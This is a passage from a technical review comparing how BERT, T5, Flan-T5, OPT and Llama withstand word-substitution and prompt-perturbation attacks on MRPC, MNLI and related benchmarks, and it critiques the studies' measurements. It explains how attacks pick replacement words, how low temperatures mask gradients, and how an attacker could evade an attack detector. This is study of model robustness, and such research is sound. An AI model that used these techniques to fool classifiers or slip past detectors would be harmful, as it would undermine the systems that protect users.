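To check the labels, two of the paper's authors judged 100 altered MNLI pairs. On average, they gave the same answer as before the attack for 87.5% of the pairs, compared with about 92% agreement among the original annotators. They did not check MRPC, where the altered sentences contain phrases such as "Junes 15, liken with 27.3 million VHS cassettes". Readers can still understand this, but judging paraphrase may depend on finer differences than judging inference.

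Shi and Huang used a different rule to keep the correct answer. Their attack replaces words that the two sentences share, which can change what both mean as long as the relation between them stays the same. For example, it changes "purpose of life" to "measure of value" in two questions that ask the same thing. They should remain paraphrases, but BERT went from 99.4% confidence that they were to 85.2% confidence that they weren't. In two unrelated questions, the attack might put "credit score" in both, so that one asks how to get a credit score back and the other asks for the best credit score software.

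Under attack, BERT's overall accuracy fell from 97.0% to 23.8% on MRPC and from 94.3% to 24.1% on QQP, a set of Quora question pairs. The starting figures are high because half the test examples were artificial non-paraphrases, which are easy to recognize before the attack. The same BERT model scored 84.2% on the ordinary MRPC test set. Pretraining gave BERT no advantage over DIIN, an older convolutional network, which ended at 24.3% on MRPC. BiMPM, another older network, ended at 1.7%.

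For each data set, Shi and Huang took 100 altered pairs that BERT had misclassified and had three crowdworkers label each pair. The majority agreed with the intended label for 88% of the MRPC pairs and 79% of the QQP pairs, compared with 95% and 92% for unaltered pairs. Wrong labels therefore explain only a small part of BERT's errors on altered MRPC pairs and perhaps a fifth of its errors on altered QQP pairs.

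Training on altered examples raised BERT's accuracy under a new attack to 87.0% on MRPC and 66.0% on QQP. But its accuracy on ordinary MRPC non-paraphrases fell from 66.4% to 55.2%. BERT had learned to reject unrelated sentences that share a few words, but had become worse at rejecting real news sentences that are similar but not equivalent.

### RTE and a benchmark of defences

Most studies of live attacks on BERT have not used RTE. Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues used SNLI and MNLI for inference. Yin and colleagues left out several GLUE data sets because they were small or contained only short sentences. RTE's small size is a sensible reason to avoid it, but leaving it out means there are few BERT results to compare with any T5 result on RTE.

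The nearest substitute is SciTail, an inference data set made from science questions. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, included it in a benchmark of defences for the base sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings on whole test sets. Of their six data sets, MRPC and SciTail are sentence-pair tasks of the kind considered here, two contain single movie-review sentences, and two contain multiple-choice questions.

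They compared eight defences. The best was TTSO++, their own variant of a method that changes how the model's scores are calculated during training. The table gives accuracy under attack with no defence and with TTSO++.

| Data set and model | Clean accuracy, no defence, % | TextFooler, no defence, % | TextFooler, TTSO++, % | TextBugger, no defence, % | TextBugger, TTSO++, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
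| MRPC, BERT | 84.4 | 2.3 | 42.5 | 3.3 | 40.9 |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | 87.0 | 6.1 | 50.4 | 9.6 | 42.9 |
| MRPC, DeBERTa | 87.9 | 3.0 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 55.1 |
| SciTail, BERT | 92.8 | 44.5 | 54.5 | 32.2 | 49.9 |
| SciTail, RoBERTa | 93.6 | 42.8 | 53.2 | 31.7 | 49.1 |
| SciTail, DeBERTa | 95.5 | 47.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 | 51.3 |

Against TextFooler, TTSO++ recovered about half of the lost accuracy on MRPC and about a fifth on SciTail, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. TTSO, the method it builds on, recovered almost as much. On MRPC, the other six methods recovered much less. Several of them add small disturbances to the token vectors during training, and the best of these raised BERT's MRPC accuracy under TextFooler to only 11.5%.

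SciTail looks much harder to attack than MRPC, but this may be partly due to the software. TextAttack has a rule that lets TextFooler change only the hypothesis. The rule doesn't cover MRPC, but it may have applied to SciTail. TextFooler did more damage than TextBugger to all three undefended models on MRPC and on the two movie-review data sets, but less on SciTail, which is consistent with TextFooler being restricted to one sentence there while TextBugger was not.

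The success of TTSO++ also needs checking, because a model can resist an attack merely by giving it uninformative scores. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains how. A classifier produces a raw output *l* for each label and converts these outputs into probabilities. Dividing them all by a number *T*, called the temperature, gives

*p*(*c*) = exp(*l*_c / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ / *T*).

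Suppose the raw outputs for two labels are 4 and 0, and deleting a word changes them to 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first label's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.95, so the attack can measure the word's importance. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability rounds to 1 both before and after the deletion, so the word seems unimportant and the attack can't identify which words to replace. The lower temperature doesn't make the classifier more robust. Its answers stay the same because dividing the outputs by the temperature never changes which one is largest.

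TTSO++ trains with a temperature of 10 plus half the entropy of the prediction (a measure of uncertainty), which comes to at most 10.35 with two labels. Wang and Lin argue that the high temperature softens the model's predictions and makes it truly more robust. However, a model trained this way needs raw outputs about ten times as large to reach the same confidence. If the attack's scores are then computed at a temperature of 1, they will be extreme, as in the example above. Wang and Lin don't say which temperature applied during the attacks. Repeating the attacks at several temperatures would show how much of the gain is real.

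### What near-zero scores cannot show

When an attack drives every model's accuracy close to zero, their ranking is weak evidence of which is sturdier. On MRPC, TextFooler left BERT with 40 correct answers out of 1,725 and DeBERTa with 51. RoBERTa kept 105, too large a difference to attribute to sampling error, yet it scored lowest of the three on SciTail. Larger models can also end up near zero. Wang and Lin also tested BGE-M3, an encoder with about five times as many parameters as BERT-Base, and it scored 4.8% on MRPC under attack.

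A pair can survive because the attack runs out of replacements, for example when a sentence consists mostly of names and stop words, so the few surviving pairs may not be the ones the model handles best. A score of 3% can therefore depend as much on the attack's list of synonyms as on the model. Stricter rules about replacements also raise scores, because they leave the attack fewer replacements to try.

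When attacks reduce models to very low accuracy, perturbation rates still differ and can rank the models differently than accuracy does. BERT-Attack cut accuracy on MNLI to 9.6% for ESIM and 13.2% for BERT-Large, but it had to replace 21.7% of the words to defeat ESIM and only 7.4% to defeat BERT-Large. Li and colleagues suggest that encoding the two sentences separately gives ESIM some protection.

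Milder tests leave accuracy high enough to compare models. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) used a fixed version of MNLI with one randomly chosen word misspelled in each hypothesis. On the matched half, BERT-Large fell from 86.0% to 79.5% and RoBERTa-Large from 90.0% to 85.3%. BERT lost 7.6% of its original accuracy, about the same as a simple recurrent network (7.4%), while RoBERTa lost 5.2%. The misspellings weren't chosen to exploit a model's weak points, so this test measures resistance to ordinary noise rather than to an attacker.

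A live attack with a tight limit on changes is better for comparing models. Under Yin and colleagues' 15% limit, no model's accuracy fell to near zero, and RoBERTa held up clearly better than BERT. When they raised the limit to 45% on MNLI, the attacks' average success rate rose to about 70%, with about 20% of the words changed. If BERT and T5 score 2% and 5% under an unrestricted attack, their scores under a tight limit could be far apart or almost equal.

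## Live attacks on T5 and Flan-T5

Attacks on T5's input sentences have given very different results. Yang and colleagues overturned most of T5's correct answers on MRPC at every model size. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, reported no successful attacks on Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. Neither study attacked MNLI or RTE, and both have problems that limit what they show about T5 and BERT.

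### MRPC at five model sizes

Yang and colleagues compared T5 with OPT and Llama, two families of decoder-only models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. They fine-tuned every model for each data set and posed the task as a question, such as "Do these two sentences mean the same thing?" Their attack, adapted from the geometry attack, uses the model's gradients to choose replacement words. The T5 sizes match those in the original release, whose models had already been trained on labelled MRPC pairs.

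| Model | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % | Attack success rate, % | Perturbation rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-60M | 80.5 | 3.3 | 95.9 | 7.2 |
| T5-220M | 80.4 | 6.3 | 92.0 | 11.0 |
| T5-770M | 89.2 | 19.9 | 77.7 | 12.0 |
| T5-3B | 85.8 | 10.7 | 87.4 | 9.2 |
| T5-11B | 88.8 | 7.1 | 92.0 | 8.7 |
| OPT-125M | 83.2 | 65.0 | 21.8 | 3.3 |
| OPT-350M | 89.6 | 67.4 | 24.7 | 4.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 91.3 | 77.2 | 15.5 | 4.2 |
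| OPT-2.7B | 91.3 | 78.5 | 14.0 | 5.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 91.0 | 79.0 | 13.1 | 5.8 |
| OPT-13B | 92.5 | 81.8 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama-7B | 92.8 | 82.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama-13B | 92.0 | 81.1 | 11.9 | 7.4 |

T5 lost more than three quarters of its correct answers under attack at every size, while no OPT or Llama model lost more than a quarter. Making T5 larger didn't reliably help. The attack succeeded as often against T5-11B as against T5-220M, which is 50 times smaller. T5-770M resisted the attack best, by a margin too wide to be sampling error on about 1,700 test pairs. But Yang and colleagues give only one result per model, and the sizes might rank differently if the fine-tuning were repeated.

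Better fine-tuning might have made T5 more accurate. T5-220M's clean accuracy of 80.4% is below the 84.4% that Wang and Lin got from BERT-Base, although T5-Base beat BERT-Base on MRPC in tests by T5's developers.

T5's scores under attack are also lower than synonym swaps can easily explain. About 32% of MRPC pairs are not paraphrases. T5-11B got 11% of all pairs wrong before the attack, so even if all those errors were on non-paraphrases, its correct "not equivalent" answers covered about 21% of the test set. Under attack it got only 7% of all pairs right, so the attack must have overturned at least two thirds of those answers. This is odd because replacing words usually makes two sentences look less alike, which should support a "not equivalent" answer.

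One possible explanation is that T5 often output text that was neither label. Yang and colleagues count any output except the correct label as an error, and their attack is designed to make the correct label less likely without steering the model towards the other label. BERT can't make this kind of error because its output layer always picks a label. If many of T5's errors were of this kind, restricting it to the two labels would make it look considerably more robust.

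### The other four data sets

Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on four datasets: IMDB (whole movie reviews), SST-2 (single sentences from movie reviews), AGNews (news stories sorted into four topics) and DBpedia (encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 categories). The table gives attack success rates in percent, with two figures where the published numbers conflict.

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | AGNews | DBpedia |
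|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-60M | 84.9 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| T5-220M | 94.6 | 86.2 | 41.0 | 58.2 |
| T5-770M | 83.1 | 94.0 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| T5-3B | 64.4 | 84.4 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| T5-11B | 66.0 or 47.5 | 76.7 | 15.3 or 8.1 | 11.1 |
| OPT, six sizes | 15.0–23.0 | 10.4–18.5 | 18.1–28.3 | 20.2–29.4 |
| Llama, two sizes | 13.0–13.5 | 15.3–15.7 | 17.7–21.6 | 23.3–26.6 |

On DBpedia and AGNews, each increase in T5's size made it harder to attack. On SST-2, the attack success rate rose with size up to 770 million parameters and then fell. T5-770M was therefore the easiest T5 to attack on SST-2, yet it was the hardest on MRPC. Yang and colleagues suggest that attackers may be able to identify influential words more precisely from a larger model's gradients, which would offset the benefit of size. This could explain why robustness stays flat as models grow, but not why the same model is the most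 robust on one data set and the least robust on another.

The conflicting IMDB figures come from two of the paper's tables. The main results give T5-11B an attack success rate of 66.0%, but all four numbers in that row are identical to those for Flan-T5-11B in a later comparison, which gives T5-11B 47.5%. Someone probably copied the wrong row. If so, T5's robustness on IMDB improved steadily with size from 220 million parameters upwards, and the paper's remark that T5-11B lost an unusual amount of accuracy on IMDB is based on the wrong figures.

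T5-11B's reported attack success rate on AGNews, 15.3%, conflicts with its reported accuracies. Its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 84.7%, so the attack overturned 8.1% of its correct answers. The 15.3% is 100% minus the accuracy under attack, so it also counts stories that T5-11B misclassified before the attack. (T5-3B's rate on SST-2 has the same problem, but the correct figure there is 83.5%, so the error hardly matters.) If the 15.3% is right and the reported accuracy under attack is wrong, the actual accuracy under attack was about 78%. Either way, T5-11B had the lowest attack success rate and the highest accuracy under attack of all 13 models on AGNews.

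### Whether decoder-only models are sturdier

Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models are more robust than encoder-decoder models to synonym substitution. Their results on MRPC, SST-2 and IMDB fit this, but those on DBpedia don't. On DBpedia, T5-3B and T5-11B were harder to attack than any OPT or Llama model, including ones with more parameters, and T5-770M did better than OPT-1.3B. This reversal between classifying reviews and classifying encyclopedia entries suggests that a decoder-only architecture does not make a model more robust in general.

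Yang and colleagues also cite T5's higher perturbation rates as evidence that it is weaker, but this misreads the measure. They define the rate as how much of the input an attack has to change to alter the answer. A higher rate is usually taken to mean a more robust model, as Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) state in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, which shares two authors with Yang and colleagues' paper. By that interpretation, T5 is more robust than OPT on MRPC, because the attack replaced 7% to 12% of the words for T5 and only 3% to 6% for OPT.

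The low rates for OPT could mean that the attack didn't search extensively. An average MRPC pair has 53 words, so the attack changed about two or three of them for OPT and four to six for T5. It could have changed more, since it replaced 16 of 48 words, or a third, in the MRPC example printed for OPT-2.7B, although the average for that model was 5.3%. On IMDB, it changed an average of 20 to 39 words per review for T5 and 9 to 19 for OPT.

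Yang and colleagues don't say whether the average includes failed attacks, or how many rounds of replacement they allowed, so it is unclear how worrying this result is. If the average includes failures, the attack must have stopped on most OPT examples after a few replacements, and a longer search might have succeeded. If it covers only successes, a few OPT answers changed quickly and the rest withstood the later replacements, perhaps because the model is robust or because those replacements were badly chosen.

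There are reasons to think the replacements were badly chosen. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change to the input's vectors. Replacing a word changes them by more than that, so the prediction may be much worse for some models than for others. It is also unclear where the candidate words came from. Yang and colleagues write that they found them with DeepFool, but that algorithm doesn't produce words, and Meng and Wattenhofer took their candidates from WordNet.

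The scoring rule, which measures the size of a movement but ignores its direction, is probably not the main cause, because Meng and colleagues used the same rule against BERT and still succeeded almost every time on IMDB.

Their BERT results make OPT's look even more surprising. A closely related attack, limited to 20 replacements, overturned 98.7% of BERT's correct answers on IMDB, 86.2% on AGNews and 79.6% on DBpedia. For OPT-125M, which is close to BERT-Base in size, Yang and colleagues report 23.0%, 25.9% and 27.9%. Adding an output layer like BERT's raised OPT-125M's rate on IMDB to only 31.5%. Either decoder-only models are much more robust, even at 125 million parameters, or the new version of the attack worked poorly on them.

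Running TextFooler on the same OPT models would help settle this, because TextFooler needs no gradients. On BERT, Meng and colleagues report TextFooler success rates of 99.0% on IMDB, 87.6% on AGNews and 79.3% on DBpedia, all within 1.5 points of the geometry attack. If TextFooler fooled OPT far more often than the geometry attack did, the apparent advantage of decoder-only models would be mostly due to the geometry attack's failure to find replacements that work. Another check would be to give OPT the sentences that fooled T5. If OPT got many of them wrong, the direct attack on OPT had missed replacements that work.

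### What this implies about BERT

Yang and colleagues did not test BERT, so their results don't allow a direct comparison with T5. T5 looks more robust than BERT when their results are compared with Meng and colleagues' figures. T5-220M lost 94.6% of its correct answers on IMDB, 41.0% on AGNews and 58.2% on DBpedia, a smaller share than BERT lost on each dataset. T5-60M also lost a smaller share than BERT on all three, despite being about half the size of BERT-Base.

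This is weak evidence, since the attacks are related but not the same. The BERT version took its candidate words from a pretrained BERT and measured movement in the vector that feeds the output layer, while the T5 version measured movement in the input's vectors. If the attack searched OPT badly, it may not have searched T5 thoroughly either. None of the shared data sets involves sentence pairs. On MRPC, the closest BERT result is Wang and Lin's, in which BERT-Base's accuracy fell to 2.3% under TextFooler. T5-220M's 6.3% comes from a different attack, and both numbers are so near zero that the gap means little.

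### Low precision, LoRA and output layers

Yang and colleagues saved memory with two methods that researchers attacking BERT seldom need. They stored each model's weights as 8-bit numbers and fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to each layer. They varied these choices on IMDB to see whether they affected robustness.

| Model and setting | Attack success rate, % |
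|---|---|
| T5-770M, 16-bit / 8-bit / 4-bit | 82.1 / 83.1 / 81.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, 16-bit / 8-bit / 4-bit | 18.7 / 18.6 / 18.2 |
| T5-770M, without / with LoRA | 83.5 / 83.1 |
| OPT-1.3B, without / with LoRA | 18.5 / 18.6 |
| OPT-2.7B, without / with LoRA | 16.5 / 16.8 |

None of the changes moved the rate by more than two points, so they can't account for the gap of over 60 points between T5-770M and OPT-1.3B. This makes results from LoRA models easier to compare with results from ordinary fine-tuning, though Yang and colleagues did not repeat the test on MRPC.

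The output layer made more difference, but only to small models. It made OPT-125M easier to attack but also raised its clean accuracy from 86.2% to 90.7%, so accuracy under attack fell only from 66.4% to 62.2%. For OPT-1.3B, accuracy under attack rose slightly. A model without an output layer has to pick the label from its whole vocabulary, which Yang and colleagues think is harder for a small model. They did not try an output layer on T5, which would have been a more useful test of how T5 differs from BERT.

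### Flan-T5 against T5

Flan-T5 was instruction-tuned, meaning it was fine-tuned on tasks that come with written instructions. Yang and colleagues put the number of tasks at over a thousand. They compared Flan-T5 with T5 only on IMDB.

| Size | T5, attack success rate, % | Flan-T5, attack success rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| 60M | 84.9 | 89.7 |
| 220M | 94.6 | 88.6 |
| 770M | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| 3B | 64.4 | 74.9 |
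| 11B | 47.5 | 66.0 |

Flan-T5 did worse than T5 at four of the five sizes. It did better at 220 million parameters, but T5's clean accuracy was unusually low at that size (80.1%, against 87.8% for Flan-T5), so that T5 model may simply have been poor. The duplicated numbers affect the 11B row. If the wrong labels are the ones in this comparison, Flan-T5 also did better at 11B, and did worse at only three of the five sizes.

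Yang and colleagues explain this by noting that Flan-T5's instruction tuning included data similar to IMDB. This may have taught it to rely on the most telling words in a review, which an attacker can find more easily. By the same argument, T5 should be easier to attack on tasks from its own pretraining mixture. That mixture included MRPC and SST-2, and the larger T5 models did much worse on them than on AGNews and DBpedia. But MRPC and SST-2 have only two labels each, while AGNews has four and DBpedia has 14, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier training.

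T5 and Flan-T5 also differ in more than instruction tuning, because Flan-T5 started from a version of T5.1.1 rather than the original T5 weights. A fair test would compare Flan-T5 with that starting model, with both fine-tuned the same way.

### No successes against Flan-T5

Gidatkar and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about Flan-T5, describing it and RoBERTa as remarkably resilient. They tested the base versions of Flan-T5, BERT and RoBERTa with TextFooler and BERT-Attack. TextFooler overturned 93.75% of BERT's correct answers and none of Flan-T5's. BERT-Attack overturned all of BERT's correct answers and none of RoBERTa's.

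The data sets are SST-2 and SQuAD v2, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Neither is a paraphrase or inference task. BERT and Flan-T5 were reportedly tested on SST-2, and RoBERTa and Flan-T5 on SQuAD, but the results aren't separated by data set. The inputs averaged about nine words, too short to include a Wikipedia passage. Yang and colleagues report an average of 20 words for SST-2 sentences, so these inputs may be the short phrases in SST-2's training data.

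A bigger problem is that BERT got only 48 of 100 clean examples right, about what guessing would achieve on a two-way task. The most likely reason is that nobody had fine-tuned it, so the weights in its output layer were more or less random. Such a classifier gives both labels similar scores, so a small change to the input can easily change its prediction. TextFooler changed 45 of the 48 correct answers, but they had probably been correct by luck.

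Flan-T5's clean accuracy was lower still, at 35%. This can't be typical of the model, because Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, measured 94.8% for the large version on SST-2 using only written instructions. Flan-T5 may have answered properly while the software misread its output, or the software may have recorded the same label for every input. If seven of the 20 examples had that label, clean accuracy would be 35% and the attack success rate would be zero, as reported. That zero would look like perfect robustness, but only because the recorded label never changed, as with a classifier that always answers "equivalent" on MRPC.

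The sample seems to have been 20 examples. One table lists seven failed attacks on RoBERTa and 13 examples skipped because RoBERTa misclassified them, so its clean accuracy was 35%. The summary table lists 20% for the same model, with the same number of queries. BERT-Attack succeeded seven times against BERT, whose clean accuracy was also 35%. If Flan-T5 was also tested on 20 examples, TextFooler attacked only seven of its answers.

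If the attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails seven times in a row is (1 − *p*)⁷. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35.

No successes in seven attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. For RoBERTa, if the 20% figure is right, there were only four attempts and the limit is about 53%. Both limits are far below BERT's 93.75%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The clean accuracies suggest that the classifiers were faulty, which could explain it.

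BERT-Attack made about 240 queries for each RoBERTa example because it kept trying replacements and never succeeded. A model that always gave the same answer would produce a high count too. Gidatkar and colleagues also infer from these queries that robust models need a lot of computing power, but the count measures the work of running the attack.

Gidatkar and colleagues most likely altered the test sentences, as TextFooler normally does, rather than the instructions given to the model. The paper's description doesn't make this clear, and the software it names also underlies PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how well they cope with altered instructions. But the paper's pseudocode runs the attack on each test example in turn, and its tables count successes, failures and skipped examples separately. An attack on a shared instruction wouldn't produce such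 counts.

### Attacks on the instruction

Zhu and colleagues divide a model's input into a prompt, which explains the task, and a sample, which is the text to classify. They change only the prompt, looking for a version that causes errors across the whole data set. For example, TextFooler replaced "answer" with "address" in the prompt "calculate the answer to the following problem". Because the samples don't change, their correct labels stay the same.

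They measure the damage as a performance drop rate, the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses:

1 − (accuracy with the altered prompt / accuracy with the original prompt).

The table gives the average drop over seven attacks, two of which replace words. The others introduce typos, add irrelevant text or use prompts translated from other languages. The paper's "T5-large" is Flan-T5-large, and PromptBench lists the same figures under "T5-Large", so readers can easily mistake them for results on the original T5.

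| Model | MNLI: clean accuracy / drop, % | RTE: clean accuracy / drop, % | MRPC: clean accuracy / drop, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 81.4 / 8 | 84.2 / 8 | 80.8 / 17 |
| Flan-UL2 | 83.5 / 6 | 93.3 / 2 | 86.0 / 6 |
| ChatGPT | 76.7 / 13 | 80.7 / 9 | 72.7 / 22 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 57.3 / 32 | 47.7 / 68 | 49.2 / 84 |

A 17% drop would lower Flan-T5-large's MRPC score from 80.8% to about 67%, roughly what it would get by always answering "equivalent". Word replacement did more damage than most other attacks. Averaged over all 13 data sets, TextFooler reduced Flan-T5-large's performance by 20% and BERT-Attack by 21%, while typos from TextBugger reduced it by 9%. The results vary widely from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 26 points for Flan-T5-large's drop on MRPC.

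The two encoder-decoder models, Flan-T5-large and the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2, were much more robust than the decoder-only Llama2, the reverse of Yang and colleagues' result on MRPC. But Llama2 performed poorly on these tasks even with the original prompts, and it had not been fine-tuned on them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 were more robust because they were trained on large supervised data sets and may have memorized examples. A model trained on many MRPC pairs may still perform the task when given two news sentences and a garbled instruction.

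The effect of adding three solved examples to the prompt supports this explanation. Across all the models, the examples roughly halved the average drop on MRPC, from 44% to 24% for prompts that describe the task directly. They show the model which task to perform but don't make the sentences easier to compare.

The original T5 takes no full written instruction, only a few words that mark the task and the two sentences. *Exploring the Robustness of the Natural Language Inference Capabilties of T5*, a bachelor's thesis from Karlsruhe (Grötzinger, 2021), changes those words but not the sentences. It tests the released T5-Base, without further fine-tuning, on MNLI's matched validation set.

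| Change to the input format | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 86.07 |
| "nli" instead of "mnli" | 86.11 |
| Both colons removed | 85.85 |
| "hypothesis:" removed | 84.30 |
| "premise:" removed | 80.45 |
| "hypothesis:" and "premise:" both removed | 0 |
| "hypo" instead of "hypothesis" | 0 |
| Premise placed before the hypothesis | 59.02 |
| Unrelated sentence added after "mnli" | 56.94 |

It's hard to predict from these results which changes will matter. Removing "hypothesis:" lowered T5's score by less than two points, but shortening the word to "hypo" left it with no correct answers. When Grötzinger removed both markers, T5 stopped producing labels. It output a placeholder from its pretraining task and then repeated parts of the input, apparently because without the markers the text no longer triggered the classification task.

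Raffel and colleagues' example about pigeons puts the premise first, but Grötzinger's results show that the released model works far better with the hypothesis first. Someone who copied the example's order would measure a clean accuracy of 59% instead of 86%, and any attack would start from that lower accuracy. Fine-tuning on the chosen format should remove the problem, since the model would learn the new order.

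These tests measure how reliably a model recognizes its task, not how well it compares two sentences after an attack replaces a few words. They can't show whether T5 is more robust than BERT, because a fine-tuned BERT has no instruction to alter. Its output layer can only do the task it was trained for. The tests do show why an attack on T5 must leave the format words unchanged. A search that could change "hypothesis" might find a single replacement that makes T5 fail on every MNLI pair without changing either sentence.

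## The same attacks run across many model families

Most of the BERT and T5 results so far come from separate groups of studies, which used different attacks, software and thresholds. Gupta and colleagues removed many of these differences by fine-tuning 19 models from five families on MNLI and running the same five attacks on all of them. BERT isn't one of the 19, so it can't be ranked against T5 from their results, but they did test T5 and two close relatives of BERT. They also measured how much of an attack's apparent success is real.

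### Nineteen models and five attacks

The models are RoBERTa and DeBERTa in two sizes each, GPT-2 in four, OPT in six and T5 in five. They range from the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to the largest OPT, with 13 billion. Gupta and colleagues trained all of them for three epochs, at a learning rate picked from six candidates in a short trial run. They trained 16 of the models three times with different random seeds, and the other three, which were too big for one GPU, once.

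The five attacks are TextFooler, BAE, PWWS, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which misspells important words instead of replacing them. Each attack ran on 100 pairs from MNLI's matched validation set and 100 news stories from AGNews. In the paper's MNLI examples, TextFooler changed only the hypothesis, as TextAttack's rule requires, while the other attacks changed premises too.

TextAttack didn't support T5 classifiers at the time, so Gupta and colleagues wrote that support themselves. They don't explain how they converted T5's text outputs into label scores, and this choice can make T5 look more robust than it is. They released their code, so others can check how they did it.

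The paper charts the success rates for individual models, and its discussion gives a number for only one of them: TextFooler overturned 94.9% of GPT-2-XL's correct MNLI answers. The discussion doesn't describe T5 or any other family as more or less robust than the rest. The uncorrected rates on MNLI must have been above 50%, though, because correcting for altered labels and detected attacks lowered DeepWordBug's success rate by 51.5 points and the other attacks' rates by more. The first version of the paper gives the drop as "at least 51.5%", which suggests that this was the smallest drop for any model. If so, DeepWordBug overturned more than half of every T5 model's correct MNLI answers.

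GPT-2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, lost nearly all its accuracy under TextFooler. It is decoder-only, like the OPT models that held up well against Yang and colleagues' attack. The two results don't directly contradict each other because the tasks and model families differ, but the GPT-2-XL result strengthens the suspicion that Yang and colleagues' attack searched poorly for adversarial examples on OPT.

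With 100 pairs, small differences between models would mean little. An attack starts only from the pairs a model classifies correctly, perhaps 85 of them. Two success rates near 90% would have to differ by about nine points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and two rates near 50% by about 15 points.

### A success rate that checks the label

One of the printed pairs has a premise about "these three strategies" and a hypothesis that the paper discusses seven, so the correct label is contradiction. PWWS replaced "three" with "leash", an old hunting term for a set of three animals, and T5-Base changed its answer to neutral. Neutral is sensible because most readers would no longer recognize a number in the premise, but the usual attack success rate counts it as an error.

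Gupta and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure. Let *C* be the set of examples a model answers correctly and *x*′ the altered version of example *x*. The corrected success rate is

(1 / |*C*|) × Σ *E*(*x*′) · *U*(*x*′) · *K*(*x*′), summed over every *x* in *C*.

- *E*(*x*′) is 1 if the model's answer to *x*′ differs from the original correct label.
- *U*(*x*′) is 1 if a detector takes *x*′ for ordinary text.
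- *K*(*x*′) is 1 if the correct label of *x*′ is still that of *x*.

Each is 0 otherwise, so an attack counts only if it meets all three conditions. With *E* alone, the formula gives the ordinary attack success rate.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT-Base model as the detector, training it to tell a task's training examples from versions altered by TextFooler. They used the same detector against all five attacks. A detector that flagged everything would push the corrected rate to zero, so they also report that theirs flags 6.61% of real inputs on MNLI and 0.83% on AGNews. They asked GPT-4 to label each altered example to decide whether the correct label had changed.

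The corrected rate can also undercount successful attacks. In another pair, TextFooler turned "They cannot restrict timing of the release" into "They cannot coerce timing of the discards". The original label was entailment, GPT-4 labeled the altered pair neutral, and the larger DeBERTa answered contradiction. DeBERTa was wrong by either label, but the attack counts as failed because the label had changed.

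The paper lists 12 altered MNLI pairs that changed a T5 model's answer. GPT-4 gave five of them a new label, and T5's new answer matched GPT-4's in all five. The pairs were chosen as illustrations, so we can't estimate a reliable rate from them, but they show that some of T5's apparent errors were reasonable answers to a sentence whose meaning had changed.

### What the detector and the label check each remove

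By the corrected measure, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%, which is six pairs at most.

In GPT-4's label check, three of the five attacks changed the correct label in about 40% of cases, averaged over the 19 models. These must be TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, because BAE changed it more often and DeepWordBug less often. If 40% also holds for GPT-2-XL, the label check alone would lower TextFooler's rate to about 55%. To bring the rate down to 6%, the detector would have had to catch about nine in ten of the attacks that kept the correct label.

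This split depends on which check is applied first. If the detector catches nine in ten attacks, whether or not they changed the label, applying it first would cut the rate from 94.9% to about 10%, and the label check would remove only another four points. The detector is therefore responsible for most of the fall, which is unsurprising because its training examples came from TextFooler.

The detector did worse against attacks it hadn't trained on. Gupta and colleagues report that it caught 40% to 84% of these on MNLI, excluding BAE, which got past it more easily. It isn't clear whether this range is a share of attacks, as they describe it, or of all initially correct answers, as in their formula. BAE's replacement words are hard to spot because they fit the sentence well, but they change the meaning most often. DeepWordBug's misspellings usually keep the meaning but look odd.

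The attacks changed the correct label less often on AGNews, in 11% to 32% of cases. A news story usually has many words that point to its topic, whereas one word can decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Attack success rates on MNLI therefore need more correction than those on topic classification.

The label check is useful for comparing BERT with T5, but the detector isn't. The detector is a separate model that can be paired with any classifier, so a low corrected rate may not reflect the classifier's own robustness at all. It would also be a weaker defence in practice than these results suggest, because an attacker who knew about it could search for replacements that fool both models. If the detector flags right and wrong answers equally often, rejecting every flagged input would also reduce the share of real MNLI pairs that a classifier answers correctly from 90% to 84%.

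### How far to trust GPT-4's labels

For each data set, one of the paper's authors labelled 100 altered examples from TextFooler and 100 from DeepWordBug to compare GPT-4's answers with a person's.

| Data set and attack | No label possible, by the human's judgment | GPT-4 agreed on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, TextFooler | 35% | 80.0% |
| MNLI, DeepWordBug | 17% | 84.3% |
| AGNews, TextFooler | 12% | 98.9% |
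| AGNews, DeepWordBug | 4% | 95.8% |

Gupta and colleagues put GPT-4's error rate at 10% to 20%. Errors of this size inflate the share of changed labels, because most pairs keep their label and any mistake on one of those looks like a change. Suppose the true share is *t*, GPT-4 is wrong 20% of the time, and its mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong labels. It would then report a change in

0.2 × (1 − *t*) + 0.9 × *t*

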